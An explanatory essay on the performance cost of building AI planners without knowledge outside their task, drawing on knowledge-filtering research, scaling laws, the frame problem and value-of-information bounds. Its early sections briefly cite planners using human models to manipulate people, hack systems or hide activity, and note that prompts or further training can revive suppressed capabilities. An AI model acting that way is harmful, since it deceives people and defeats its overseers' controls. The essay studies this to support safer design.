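# What an AI planner loses when it is denied knowledge from outside its task domain

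## What does it mean to deny a planner outside knowledge, and how is the cost measured?

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that predicts the effects of possible actions and uses those predictions to pick a sequence for bringing about a given outcome. Route-finders and chess programs are planners, and so is a language model put in charge of a project. One proposal for making powerful planners safer is to build them without knowledge of anything beyond their task. Such a system is a confined design. Its task domain consists of the facts, objects and actions that its designers judge necessary for the task, and everything else is out-of-domain knowledge. Confinement may make a planner worse at its task, since any fact might turn out to bear on any problem, and according to an argument from the philosophy of mind, this loss is unavoidable. The capability cost of confinement is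 how much worse a confined design does at its own task than the same design would do without the restriction.

Designers might deny a planner outside knowledge because a system with no representation of people, networks or politics cannot easily make plans that exploit them. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, argue in the essay *Thoughts on Human Models* that hacking into secure systems, hiding activity and manipulating people are all much easier with a good psychological model of humans. They add that when a plan looks good to a reviewer, this is better evidence that the plan is good if the planner had no model of reviewers. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, argues that a specific plan aimed at the outside world has to contain a good deal of information about that world. Similar reasoning lies behind STEM AI, a proposal to train a model only on problems in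 science, engineering and mathematics.

### Closed and open domains

In *Task Scoping*, Kumar, Fishman and colleagues (2020) define a planning problem by five parts: a set of states, each assigning a value to every variable in a list; a set of actions; rules that give each action's preconditions and effects; a starting state; and a goal. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest total cost. A planner built on a language model has no such list that anyone can print out, because its model of the world is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

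In a closed domain, such as chess, the stated rules specify everything that can affect the outcome. In an open domain, such as running a hospital, things that nobody listed can also matter. For example, a burst water main two streets away can shut an operating theatre.

Planning software often treats its list as complete anyway, using the closed-world assumption that any fact the system has no record of is false. *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (2026) explains that planning systems and databases do this because reasoning then requires less computation. The assumption is harmless in chess but can cause problems for a household robot. According to *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), such a robot's model will inevitably lack critical information, such as where objects are and how a particular object responds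 to an action.

### An invented example: the water-treatment plant

In an invented case, a city's water-treatment plant draws from a lake through a long intake pipe. Several times each summer, the flow in the pipe drops, the pumps overheat and shut down, and the city has to rely on its reserve tanks. The operators ask a planner to reduce these failures. It has the plant's drawings, the sensor logs, and thorough knowledge of hydraulics and water chemistry. Its designers left out ecology because they did not think a water plant needed it.

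The planner correctly infers from the pressure readings that something is narrowing the pipe. The only deposits in its model are silt and mineral scale, so it schedules more flushing and an acid wash every spring. The cause may instead be mussels, which spawn near the intake when the water warms and whose larvae settle on the pipe wall. In that case, the cheap remedy is a small dose of chlorine at the intake during the few weeks of spawning, but the planner's model contains nothing that would identify those weeks.

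The designers' judgement was reasonable. A task domain is always someone's estimate of what a task needs, and in an open domain that estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing.

### Where designers can withhold knowledge

The earliest place to remove knowledge is the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a classifier that scores documents for unwanted content and drops those above a threshold. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filter individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They either let the model read the flagged tokens without learning to predict them, or replace those tokens with a placeholder. In the water plant example, a manual on chlorine dosing might contain two sentences about mussel larvae. A document filter must drop the whole manual or keep those sentences, while a token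 filter can target the sentences alone.

Designers can also remove knowledge by changing a model's weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block of a model for biology. During training, text labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. The researchers then set that part to zero, so a single training run produced one model with the subject and one without. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts with a model that has already been trained, which is harder because the unwanted knowledge is already spread through it. Its method moves that knowledge into removable sub-networks. Masking updates as Shilov and colleagues did left its measure of remaining target knowledge at 68.4%, and the full method lowered it to 64.3%.

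If a planner has an explicit world model, designers can delete variables from it. Kumar and colleagues automate this. Their algorithm starts from the variables in the goal, adds any variable that appears in the preconditions of an action affecting those, and repeats until it finds no more. It can skip a precondition that already holds at the start and that none of the remaining actions disturbs. It then deletes every variable it hasn't reached, and the researchers prove that the reduced problem still contains an optimal plan for the original. In one Minecraft task with roughly 10^135 states, a leading planner needed over 57 minutes to find an optimal plan, but just over three and a half minutes once the irrelevant parts were removed. The planner saves time here and can still find an optimal plan, but the proof relies on the rules that the designers wrote down. If no rule connects mussels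 to pipe flow, the algorithm can't detect the omission.

Designers can also withhold knowledge at run time, by denying a planner documents, a search engine or other tools. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the benefit of such access by comparing it with extra training compute. Teaching one model to use a web browser improved its score on a question-answering benchmark by more than a 13-fold increase in training compute would have. For a model that could retrieve similar text while predicting, the equivalent increase was more than 43-fold on one dataset and smaller on others. These estimates are rough and cover models from 2023 and earlier. Run-time access can also undo an earlier restriction. Rathi and Radford note that a capable model might learn a withheld subject from a few examples retrieved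 by a search tool. At the water plant, a diver's report pasted into the task description could have the same effect.

The last place is memory between tasks. Drexler observes, as do Kumar and Garrabrant, that even a narrow task carries information about the world it comes from. As part of a scheme for building specialists on metered knowledge, Drexler proposes starting every task from the same stored state so that nothing accumulates. A planner can lose useful knowledge this way too. If it discovers one summer that the failures follow water temperature, it will have to discover that again the next year.

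### Limits on goals and actions

Designers can also make a planner safer by limiting its goals or actions, without withholding any knowledge. A planner fully trained in ecology but given no authority over the chlorine pumps can still diagnose the mussels and tell the operators, whereas the confined planner controls the pumps but cannot make the diagnosis. Training a model to refuse certain requests is also a limit on action. Rathi and Radford point out that this leaves the capability in the underlying model, so a cleverly worded prompt or further training can bring it out again.

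When Kumar and colleagues delete a variable, they also remove any action that affects only that variable. For example, without the variable for mussel larvae, fitting a larva-proof screen has no effect that the planner can represent, so the planner will never choose it. Anyone measuring the cost of missing knowledge should therefore give both versions of the planner the same tools and goal. Otherwise, a lower score might result from a difference in tools or goals rather than from missing knowledge of ecology.

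### Three measures of capability cost

Suppose, in the same invented example, that an unrestricted planner reduces the plant's shutdowns to four a year, and that a confined planner trained with the same amount of computation reduces them to nine. There are three ways to state the cost.

1. The score gap is the difference at equal compute, here five shutdowns a year.
2. The slowdown is the extra compute that buys an equal score. If the confined planner also gets down to four once its designers triple its training compute, the cost is a factor of three.
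3. A ceiling is a level that no extra compute lifts. If the confined planner levels off at seven shutdowns however much compute goes in, then seven is its ceiling.

The score gap is the easiest to measure but the hardest to compare across tasks, since five shutdowns and five points on an exam have no common unit. Expressing the loss as a slowdown gives different tasks a common unit. Davidson and colleagues define the "compute-equivalent gain" of an improvement as C′/C, where C is the training compute of the improved model and C′ is the training compute the unimproved model would need to perform as well. If the improvement is outside knowledge, this ratio is the slowdown that confinement causes.

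A standard formula shows how the measures relate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic scaling law for a model's loss, meaning its prediction error, as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute (it can also stand for data or model size), L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches and never reaches, and α sets how fast extra compute pays off. Suppose confinement raises A to A′ and leaves the rest alone. The confined model then catches up after multiplying its compute by (A′/A)^(1/α). Because α is small for language models, modest gaps turn into large multiples. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted an α of 0.093 to a modern transformer, the usual architecture for language models. At that value, a 5% rise in A costs about 1.7 times the compute.

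Now suppose that confinement raises the floor L∞ instead. The equation for the required compute then has no solution for any target between the old floor and the new one, so a developer can't reach such a target by buying more compute, as it could if confinement only slowed progress. Gundlach and colleagues mention this case in their formal definitions, where they note that the ratio may be undefined, or informally "infinite", when performance plateaus.

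The mussels show why. Suppose that scale and mussels are equally likely causes, and that the planner's logs would look the same under either. More compute gives it a finer hydraulic model of a narrowing pipe and no better guess about what is narrowing it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a general result of this kind. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

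R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the available input X resolves. No model exceeds R*, whatever its size or design, because processing can lose information about Y but cannot create any. In the mussel case H(Y) is one bit, the logs resolve none of it, and R* is zero. Majumdar separates out a "resolvable gap", which closes when somebody supplies the missing context. The theorem concerns what a model receives as input, but the reasoning extends to a confined planner if X also includes whatever the planner learned in training.

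Whether a withheld fact causes a slowdown or a ceiling therefore depends largely on whether the planner could work it out. Majumdar treats formal mathematics as having no missing context, since the problem statement fixes the answer. A prover that never saw a useful theorem can in principle derive it with extra work. Drexler offers vocabulary as a contrast, since no amount of reasoning from sources that contain no language will produce a Chinese dictionary. Much of biology, such as the spawning season of a mussel, is likewise an accident of history. Closed domains should therefore mostly show slowdowns, while open ones can also show ceilings.

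The distinction is less sharp in practice than in the algebra. If the plant's logs include water temperature, a planner with enough compute might notice that the trouble starts in warm weeks and try chlorine then, without knowing anything about mussels. It might also send a camera down the pipe if its model gives it reason to expect the camera to be worth the money. The new information would raise the limit on how well it can do.

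Telling the two apart by experiment requires models of several sizes. Researchers usually invert the slowdown and measure the confined model's effective compute, which is the least compute an unrestricted model needs to match it. Effective compute is defined even when the confined model has hit a ceiling, in which case the slowdown keeps growing as both models get bigger. But a growing slowdown does not prove that there is a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with an older type of network, the LSTM, assuming the same floor for both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, only because its α was smaller.

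### The intended loss and the loss at issue

A planner denied knowledge of ecology will fail an ecology exam, as its designers intended. The loss that counts is any decline in how well it runs the plant. Experiments on language models test withheld and retained knowledge separately. Rathi and Radford withheld medicine and tested the retained subjects on their own, including biology, the closely related subject most likely to be affected. Their largest model showed a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medicine, which measures how well the withholding worked rather than what the model lost elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues used three test sets: biology, which they removed; the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science; and general knowledge.

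Tests on retained subjects still don't directly measure how well the planner does its own task. They average over thousands of passages, few of which depend on a withheld fact, whereas the water plant's whole problem may depend on one. Shilov and colleagues caution that their loss figures may not reflect performance on practical tasks. A test built around the task itself can also miss the effect of withheld facts if the people who chose what the planner should know also write the questions. Designers who did not think of mussels when making that choice are unlikely to have included them in the test.

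## Does unbounded relevance prove that confinement must cost performance?

In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem as a technical difficulty in programming robots. The philosophical argument that confinement must always reduce a planner's performance grew out of this problem.

### The frame problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* introduces the technical version with two actions, painting an object and moving it. Designers write one rule that painting changes an object's colour and another that moving changes its position. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue and then carries it from the house to the garden. Ordinary logic lets us conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The designers can add a rule that moving an object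 doesn't change its colour, but with M actions and N properties they will need almost M × N such rules. Logicians have since more or less solved this version of the problem by finding ways to state a general default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers took over the name for the wider problem of how a reasoner can tell what is relevant without checking everything it knows. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it has to update its record of where the cup is, but not its record of the room temperature. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A simple robot can check every fact it has stored, but one with as many beliefs as a person can't do that each time it moves an arm. Many programs therefore update only what an action directly changes, and a robot that works this way may lose track of the spoon.

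In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett tells a story about three robots that each have to rescue a battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first pulls out the wagon holding the battery. It knows the bomb is on the same wagon, but doesn't infer that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb too. The second works out the consequences of every plan before acting, and the bomb goes off while it is still calculating how many times the wheels will turn. The third labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant, and the bomb goes off while it is adding to its list of things to ignore. Dennett concludes that a planner must ignore most of what it knows, and that it can't choose what to ignore by going through everything first.

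The designers of a confined planner decide in advance some of what it will ignore. They can do this safely in a closed domain, such as chess or the limited "microworlds" listed with it in the Stanford Encyclopedia, but the philosophical argument is about open domains.

### Fodor's analogy with science

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor divided the mind into two kinds of system. Modules handle perception, and each can use information only from its own small database. This is why a person who knows that the two lines in a visual illusion are equal still sees one as longer. A central system does the rest, including what Fodor called belief fixation, which is weighing the evidence and settling what to believe.

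Fodor claimed that belief fixation works like scientific hypothesis testing and shares two properties with it. The first is isotropy, meaning that the facts relevant to a hypothesis may come from anywhere in what is already known. In Fodor's phrase, "our botany constrains our astronomy". The second, which Fodor called "Quinean" after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that how well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the whole body of belief. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, give two examples of unexpected relevance. The structure of the solar system turned out to bear on the structure of the atom, and Mendel's genetics on evolution, although the biologists who rediscovered Mendel's work in the early twentieth century took it for a rival to Darwin's theory.

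If planning is both isotropic and Quinean, confinement could do damage in two ways. The planner may lack the fact that would have led it to a remedy (isotropy), and its confidence in what it does know may be wrong (the Quinean property). Suppose that, on everything known about the water plant, the chance that mineral scale is blocking the pipe is 40%, silt 10% and mussels 50%. A planner that has never heard of mussels will assign 80% to scale and 20% to silt. Each fact it holds is true and its arithmetic is correct, yet it is twice as confident in scale as it should be. It may then judge that a camera inspection isn't worth the money.

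Fodor was writing about how a mind uses the beliefs it already has, not about confined machines. Fodor's standard for a rational thinker is to use the evidence that is both relevant and available. A planner with no knowledge of ecology has no ecological evidence available, so it could meet this standard perfectly and still get the mussels wrong. An argument against confinement therefore needs a claim about what a reasoner should know, as well as what it should be able to consult. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) ask why, if rationality requires all the relevant evidence, it should stop at the evidence in one's own memory when libraries and other people's memories hold more. They raise the question to show that Fodor's standard is unreasonable, but someone who objects to confined designs could accept that rationality requires this outside evidence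 too.

### The argument, premise by premise

Extended in this way, the argument runs as follows.

1. Any fact may turn out to bear on any problem.
2. A confined planner lacks some facts.
3. So there are solutions that it will miss.
4. So it must do worse on hard problems, including those of its own task.

The trouble with the first premise is the word "may". Isotropy implies that any fact may bear on any problem, but the argument requires something closer to the claim that, for every hard problem, some fact outside the task domain does bear on it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as any guest at a wedding may be allergic to nuts without it following that one of them is.

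Some philosophers reject even the first claim. *Contra Isotropy* traces it to a picture of the universe as one connected causal system, and argues that the resulting view of relevance conflicts with both ordinary judgement and successful scientific practice. Even if the picture is right, it may not matter much for planning, because a causal connection can be too weak to affect any decision. For example, the moon's gravity pulls on the water in the intake pipe, but too weakly to change how an operator should run the pumps.

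A connection can also run entirely through something that the planner already measures. Suppose a drought upstream affects the pipe only by warming the lake. Once the planner has the lake's temperature, news of the drought adds nothing to its forecast for the pipe. Statisticians say that the temperature "screens off" the drought, and write this as

P(Y | T, F) = P(Y | T)

where Y is the state of the pipe, T the temperature and F the fact about the drought. How often a planner needs outside facts therefore depends partly on how well its instruments cover the routes by which the outside world reaches its task.

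Fodor's puzzle about "fridgeons" shows how easily facts can be connected. A particle is defined as a fridgeon whenever Fodor's refrigerator is on, so switching on the refrigerator changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Sperber and Wilson answer that nothing further follows from a particle's being a fridgeon, whereas someone who learns that food has been in a refrigerator can infer that it will keep longer. In planning, then, a fact is relevant to a problem only if knowing it could lead to a better choice (decision theorists call the expected size of the improvement the value of information). If relevance means this, the first premise is much less obvious than it sounded.

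Whether outside knowledge matters also depends on the domain. Dennett retells a puzzle from McCarthy in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Somebody proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, they reply that it doesn't rule one out either. The bridge doesn't solve the puzzle, because everyone understands that only the listed facts count, but it may be the best plan at a real river. A planner that knew only about boats would lose nothing on the puzzle but might do badly at the river, even though the puzzle is harder.

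The second premise is true of every planner. Dietrich and Fields point out that any system has encountered only a tiny sample of all facts, and that accident largely determined which ones. If lacking some facts were enough to prove a loss of capability, it would prove one for the unrestricted planner too. To prove that confinement reduces capability, one must show that the particular facts the unrestricted planner has and the confined one lacks make a difference.

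The third step assumes that a planner without the useful fact has no other way to reach an equally good solution, which is not always true. The confined planner at the water plant could send a mechanical scraper down the pipe whenever pressure readings show that it is narrowing. The scraper would remove mussels, silt and scale alike, so the planner would not need to know which was there. This would cost more than a few weeks of chlorine, but it would still clear the pipe. In other cases the planner can recover the missing fact by deriving it, as a theorem prover can, or by making an observation. The step therefore holds only for solutions with no adequate substitute inside the domain.

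Problems are hard for different reasons. One may require a very long search through possibilities that the planner already understands, another may involve poor measurements, and a third may need an idea from an unexpected field. Only the last kind clearly becomes harder for a planner without outside knowledge. If "hard problem" means a problem of that kind, the conclusion is true by definition and doesn't establish how many such problems exist. Examples such as Mendel and the atom don't establish the number either, because people remember them for their surprising connections, and a list of such examples leaves out the hard problems that specialists solved with what they already knew.

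### What follows, and what would have to be added

The premises do support the weak conclusion that, for any fixed boundary, some problem's best solution requires knowledge from outside it. Such a problem can be constructed from any outside fact that the planner can neither derive nor observe, by making the solution depend on that fact. For example, a hydraulics planner might have one attempt to open a safe whose combination is the year in which two countries signed a certain treaty. This construction hardly depends on isotropy, since it requires only one fact that is permanently out of the planner's reach.

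Opening that safe isn't part of running a water plant, but isotropy means that designers can't rule out such cases in the planner's own work just by reading a list of subjects. *Holism Without Tears* argues more generally that if essentially anything could bear on anything else, the boundaries on what a reasoner should ideally look at can't be drawn, at least in principle. The word "ideally" limits this claim. Even if nobody can draw a boundary that never excludes anything useful, it might be possible to draw one that excludes something useful only once in a thousand problems, which would be good enough for many tasks.

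The strong conclusion is that a confined planner does noticeably worse on the hard problems of its task in general. To reach it, one has to know how often the best solution crosses the boundary and what the planner can do instead when it does. A simple piece of bookkeeping shows how these quantities combine:

average loss = q × [(1 − r) × g + r × d]

Here q is the share of the task's hard problems for which an unrestricted planner's best solution would use an outside fact. The confined planner can find a substitute for a share r of those problems, either by taking a longer route inside the domain or by recovering the fact. Its average loss per problem is d when it can find a substitute and g when it can't.

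Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 50 points on a performance scale and d is 5. If one hard problem in twenty crosses the boundary and the planner finds a substitute for four in five of them, the average loss is 0.05 × (10 + 4), or 0.7 points. If half the problems cross it and the planner finds a substitute for only one in five, the average loss is 0.5 × (40 + 1), or 20.5 points. Isotropy is compatible with both results and almost anything in between. It gives a reason not to assume that q is zero, but it doesn't provide an estimate of q.

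The average loss may also be the wrong measure. If one missed fact in a thousand would lead a planner to poison a reservoir, the design could be unacceptable even though the average loss is tiny. In that setting, the weak conclusion is useful by itself, because it gives designers a reason not to treat a good record on past problems as proof that the boundary is safe.

### Is thinking like science?

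Much of the philosophical literature is about whether Fodor's analogy with science holds for ordinary thought. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers argues that the analogy makes the mind look more mysterious than it is. Science is public and social, relies on written records, and changes over months, years or even centuries. A person's thinking is private, often has no outside support, and takes seconds or minutes. Carruthers sees no reason to suppose that one unaided mind can do what science does.

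In *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition*, Fuller and Samuels (2014) object that Fodor confuses several distinct claims about the holistic nature of scientific inference. The claim that evidence for a theory may come from any field is different from, and far more plausible than, the claim that a scientist must survey every field before accepting a theory. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) replies that Fuller and Samuels overlook subtleties in Fodor's arguments and that the analogy between everyday thought and scientific inference remains useful. It concludes that the two are alike, though not in precisely the way Fodor claimed.

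This dispute is about human minds, and an artificial planner need not resemble one. A planner that has a minute to choose a delivery route is in much the same position as Carruthers's lone thinker. But a planner might also work on one research problem for months, keep written records, and run many copies of itself that read each other's results. It would have most of the features that Carruthers says distinguish science from individual thought. On long research projects, the analogy with science may therefore fit such a planner better than it fits a person. So even if Carruthers is right about people, the reply defends confined designs mainly on quick and routine tasks.

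Carruthers also has a positive proposal. It starts from the claim that a processor that had to consider all of a person's beliefs would face an unmanageable number of combinations. Carruthers infers that the mind consists largely of modules, each working in isolation from most of the information in the others. Yet people can easily combine thoughts about horses with thoughts about landslides, and Carruthers proposes that language makes this possible. One module's output might become the sentence "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left", and another's "The toy is by the blue wall". Because both sentences describe the same toy and wall, the language system can merge them into one sentence about a long blue wall. The thinker then "hears" this sentence in inner speech, which makes its content available to all the modules.

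If this is correct, a system can think flexibly even though each of its parts is narrow. That is encouraging for engineers who want to build planners out of limited components, but it doesn't help a planner that lacks a subject altogether, because in Carruthers's model of the mind every subject is still present somewhere. A hydraulics module could output that the pipe narrows in the warm weeks, a biology module could output that larvae settle in the warm weeks, and the language system could join the two sentences. Without the biology module, the language system would have nothing to join to the sentence about the pipe.

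The computational premise is open to question too. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an internet search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion pages in a fraction of a second. So a system can search a huge store quickly without being shut out of most of it. But this doesn't explain how a reasoner would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task. Shortcuts can keep a search manageable without ensuring that it returns the right facts, and a planner needs the right facts as much as it needs a manageable search.

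Fodor later made a different argument against computational theories of the mind, which is easy to confuse with the one about relevance. *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) sets it out in ten steps. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there, so how much a thought complicates a plan depends on the plan. On the classical theory, computation responds only to the form of a mental symbol, which stays the same in every context. Fodor concludes that computation can't account for this kind of thinking.

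Ludwig and Schneider judge the argument self-defeating, because one of its premises is false by Fodor's own definitions. A premise they call crucial is that a fixed feature of a thought could only add the same amount of complexity to every plan. That seems wrong, since a key has a fixed shape but opens one door and not another. Whether the argument works matters little for confinement, because if it did, it would count against every planner that runs on a classical computer, and could not explain why a confined planner should do worse than an unrestricted one.

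### An unrestricted planner cannot consult everything either

Dietrich and Fields go further than Fodor's other critics and argue that nothing could be isotropic. People usually recognise only after the event that a fact was relevant. To be certain of overlooking nothing, a system would therefore have to examine every fact in the universe before accepting a single hypothesis. Any real system leaves most facts unexamined, some of which may be relevant, so by Fodor's definitions it is a module.

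Dietrich and Fields reject the Quinean property on similar grounds. People don't keep their beliefs in a list, but generate many on demand, such as the belief that it is dark inside one's liver. To bring every belief into line with a new one, a mind would first have to generate them all. If they are right, an unrestricted planner is a module with a larger database, and the argument from isotropy counts against both designs.

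This result depends on a strict reading of isotropy, in which a system must actually consider everything relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Fodor's central system as one that can draw on information from any source, which requires only access. An unrestricted planner may have access to its knowledge of ecology even if it never uses it. But access alone doesn't improve a plan, so a more practical objection remains, that outside knowledge helps only when the planner uses it.

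Sperber and Wilson give an example of how people normally use only part of what they know. Someone choosing a dish for a grandmother's visit buys veal, remembering that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, but does not recall that she once complained that good veal was impossible to find. Sperber and Wilson argue that no individual ever uses all the relevant evidence, and that it would be foolish to try. On their theory, information is more relevant the more it affects a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. People start with whatever comes to mind most easily and move on when its effects dwindle. Sperber and Wilson accept that people will therefore abandon some lines of thought with great hidden potential. They add that an isolated individual has no chance of making a true scientific discovery, and that only lasting collective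 enterprises such as science begin to approach the rationality that Fodor had in mind.

Dennett makes a similar point about machines. Suppose the second robot knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. It also knows that there are almost certainly no live elephants in the room, along with countless similar facts. Even with perfect knowledge, it will be blown up unless it can find in time the one fact that matters.

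The estimate of average loss should therefore also be multiplied by u, the probability that, on a problem where an outside fact would help, an unrestricted planner retrieves the fact and sees how to use it. When it fails to, it does no better than the confined planner. An unrestricted planner at the water plant, for example, might know about mussels and still order the acid wash. In the more pessimistic of the two invented cases, a u of one in ten would reduce the loss from 20.5 points to about 2.

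The objection can greatly reduce the capability loss from confinement, but the unrestricted planner still has an advantage. It can ignore ecology while the flow is normal and return to it when the acid wash fails. The designers of a confined planner decide what is relevant once, for every problem it will meet, before seeing any of them. Relevance is hard to judge that early because it depends on context. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, taking a cup out of a cupboard matters to a robot making tea because it can now fill the cup. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, taking the cup out matters because it uncovers part of the shelf.

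Dietrich and Fields's own proposal for how minds cope also favours breadth. They suggest that a thinker facing a new kind of problem should devote part of its effort to "promiscuous" search, comparing its hypothesis almost indiscriminately with beliefs that appear unrelated to it. Slight similarities, even in wording, can guide the search, since purely random comparison would almost never succeed. Such a search needs a large stock of apparently irrelevant beliefs, which confinement removes. This is a better reason than isotropy itself to expect worse performance on novel problems, because it describes how an unrestricted planner could benefit from what it knows. But Dietrich and Fields present the idea as a rough hypothesis. They claim only that it would confirm new hypotheses "some interesting percentage of the time", and they don't estimate the percentage.

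A planner's ability to draw on its knowledge also depends on how that knowledge is stored. Dennett's robots hold facts as separate statements and reason through them one at a time, so every extra fact can slow them down. A language model's knowledge is spread through its weights, and for a model of a given size, producing a word takes about the same amount of computation whether or not its training included ecology. That removes much of the searching that defeats the second and third robots, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will recall the right fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers think the frame problem also arises for neural networks. A model may answer a direct question about mussel larvae correctly and still fail to mention them when an operator gives it a summer of pressure readings, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

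## How large can the loss be in theory, and can ignorance help?

Decision theory puts a price on a missing fact by asking how much better a planner would do, on average, if it learned the fact before choosing. Write S for the fact, a for an option open to the planner and U for the payoff. The value of information is

V(S) = E[max over a of E(U | a, S)] − max over a of E(U | a)

where E stands for an expected value. The first term is the expected payoff of a planner that learns S and then takes the best option in light of it. The second is the expected payoff of a planner that has to choose without knowing S. The difference is what the planner loses when its designers withhold S.

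At the water plant, suppose that mussels cause only one blockage in ten. Plan A, scraping, gets the plant through the summer with probability 0.60 whatever the cause. Plan B, chlorine dosing with extra flushing, succeeds with probability 0.95 if mussels are to blame and 0.45 if they are not. A planner that doesn't know the cause rates plan B at 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.50, so it chooses plan A and succeeds with probability 0.600. A planner that knows the cause chooses B for mussels and A for anything else, and succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.635. Withholding the cause therefore lowers the probability of success by only 0.035, because plan B is much better than plan A when mussels are to blame, but they rarely are.

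This calculation assumes that the planner knows mussels are a possible cause and how likely they are. A planner whose training left out ecology may know neither. Suppose now that mussels cause half the blockages. A planner that knows the odds but not the cause estimates plan B's chance of success at 0.70 and chooses it. Learning the cause would raise its success rate to 0.775, so the fact is worth 0.075. A planner that doesn't know about mussels at all estimates plan B's chance at 0.45, stays with plan A and succeeds with probability 0.60. That is 0.175 below 0.775, and 0.10 of the shortfall comes from having the wrong odds. V(S) is a good measure of the loss from withholding an observation, but it can understate the loss from withholding a whole subject.

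### Why free information never hurts an ideal chooser

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that V(S) is never negative. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners of the argument, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The argument is that a planner that has learned S can still pick the option it would have picked in ignorance, so its best option is at least as good as that one. This is true whatever S turns out to be, so it is also true on average. V(S) is positive whenever some possible answer would lead the planner to a strictly better choice.

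Good's result concerns averages, so a true fact can still do harm in a particular case. A report of mussel shells on the lake shore might lead the planner to choose chlorine in a year when the problem is scale. The theorem also assumes that getting and considering the information uses no resources, and that learning it affects the outcome only through the planner's choice. The planner must have exact probabilities, update them correctly and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that puts the chance of mussels somewhere between 5% and 40%, under the plausible decision theories now available for them.

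In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. This holds exactly when someone could produce the second source from the first by discarding parts of it or adding noise. Deleting ecology from a planner's training data discards parts of it, so an ideal reasoner would never do better, on average, with the confined planner's data than with the full data, whatever the task. Blackwell's ordering usually doesn't rank two confined designs against each other, though. If one has ecology without chemistry and the other has chemistry without ecology, neither design's data can be produced from the other's, and the better design depends on what is wrong with the pipe.

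### An upper bound on the loss

Good and Blackwell settle the direction of the effect for an ideal chooser, but not its size. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, there is a general limit. Let p be the planner's probabilities for the possible states of the world before it learns S, and let p_S be its probabilities afterwards. The total variation distance between them is

TV(p_S, p) = ½ Σ |p_S(w) − p(w)|

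summed over all states w. It is the amount of probability that learning S moves from some states to others. The limit then follows in three steps.

1. Let a_S be the best option once the planner has learned S. Judged by the old probabilities, a_S is no better than the option that the uninformed planner chooses. V(S) is therefore at most the average difference between the expected payoff of a_S under p_S and its expected payoff under p.
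2. Moving an amount t of probability can change the expected value of a payoff between 0 and 1 by no more than t. So V(S) is at most the expected value of TV(p_S, p).
3. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, TV(p_S, p) ≤ √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy of p_S with respect to p. The average of D over the possible values of S is the mutual information I between the fact and the state of the world. Since the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average,

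V(S) ≤ E[TV(p_S, p)] ≤ √(I/2)

with I in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

When mussels cause one blockage in ten, learning that they are the cause moves 0.9 of the probability, and learning that they aren't moves 0.1. The expected distance, which is the first bound, is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The mutual information is 0.325 nats, which gives a second bound of about 0.40. The true loss was 0.035, so the first bound is about five times the loss and the second is more than eleven times the loss.

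Some of this slack comes from the particular plans. With other payoffs, knowing the cause could be worth up to 0.10 at these odds, because a planner that always assumes there are no mussels is wrong only one time in ten. The distance bound can also be exact. If two causes are equally likely and each has a remedy that always works on it and never on the other, knowing the cause raises the success rate from 0.5 to 1. This gain of 0.5 equals the expected distance, while the information bound is 0.59.

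The bounds are most useful for facts that carry very little information. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.01, the information bound requires I to be at most 0.0002 nats. A fact that singles out one of eight equally likely possibilities carries 2.08 nats, which pushes the bound above 1, where it no longer limits the loss. The combination of a safe carries far more. Only the information a fact adds to what the planner already knows counts toward I. If the planner already has the lake's temperature, withholding news of the upstream drought causes no loss.

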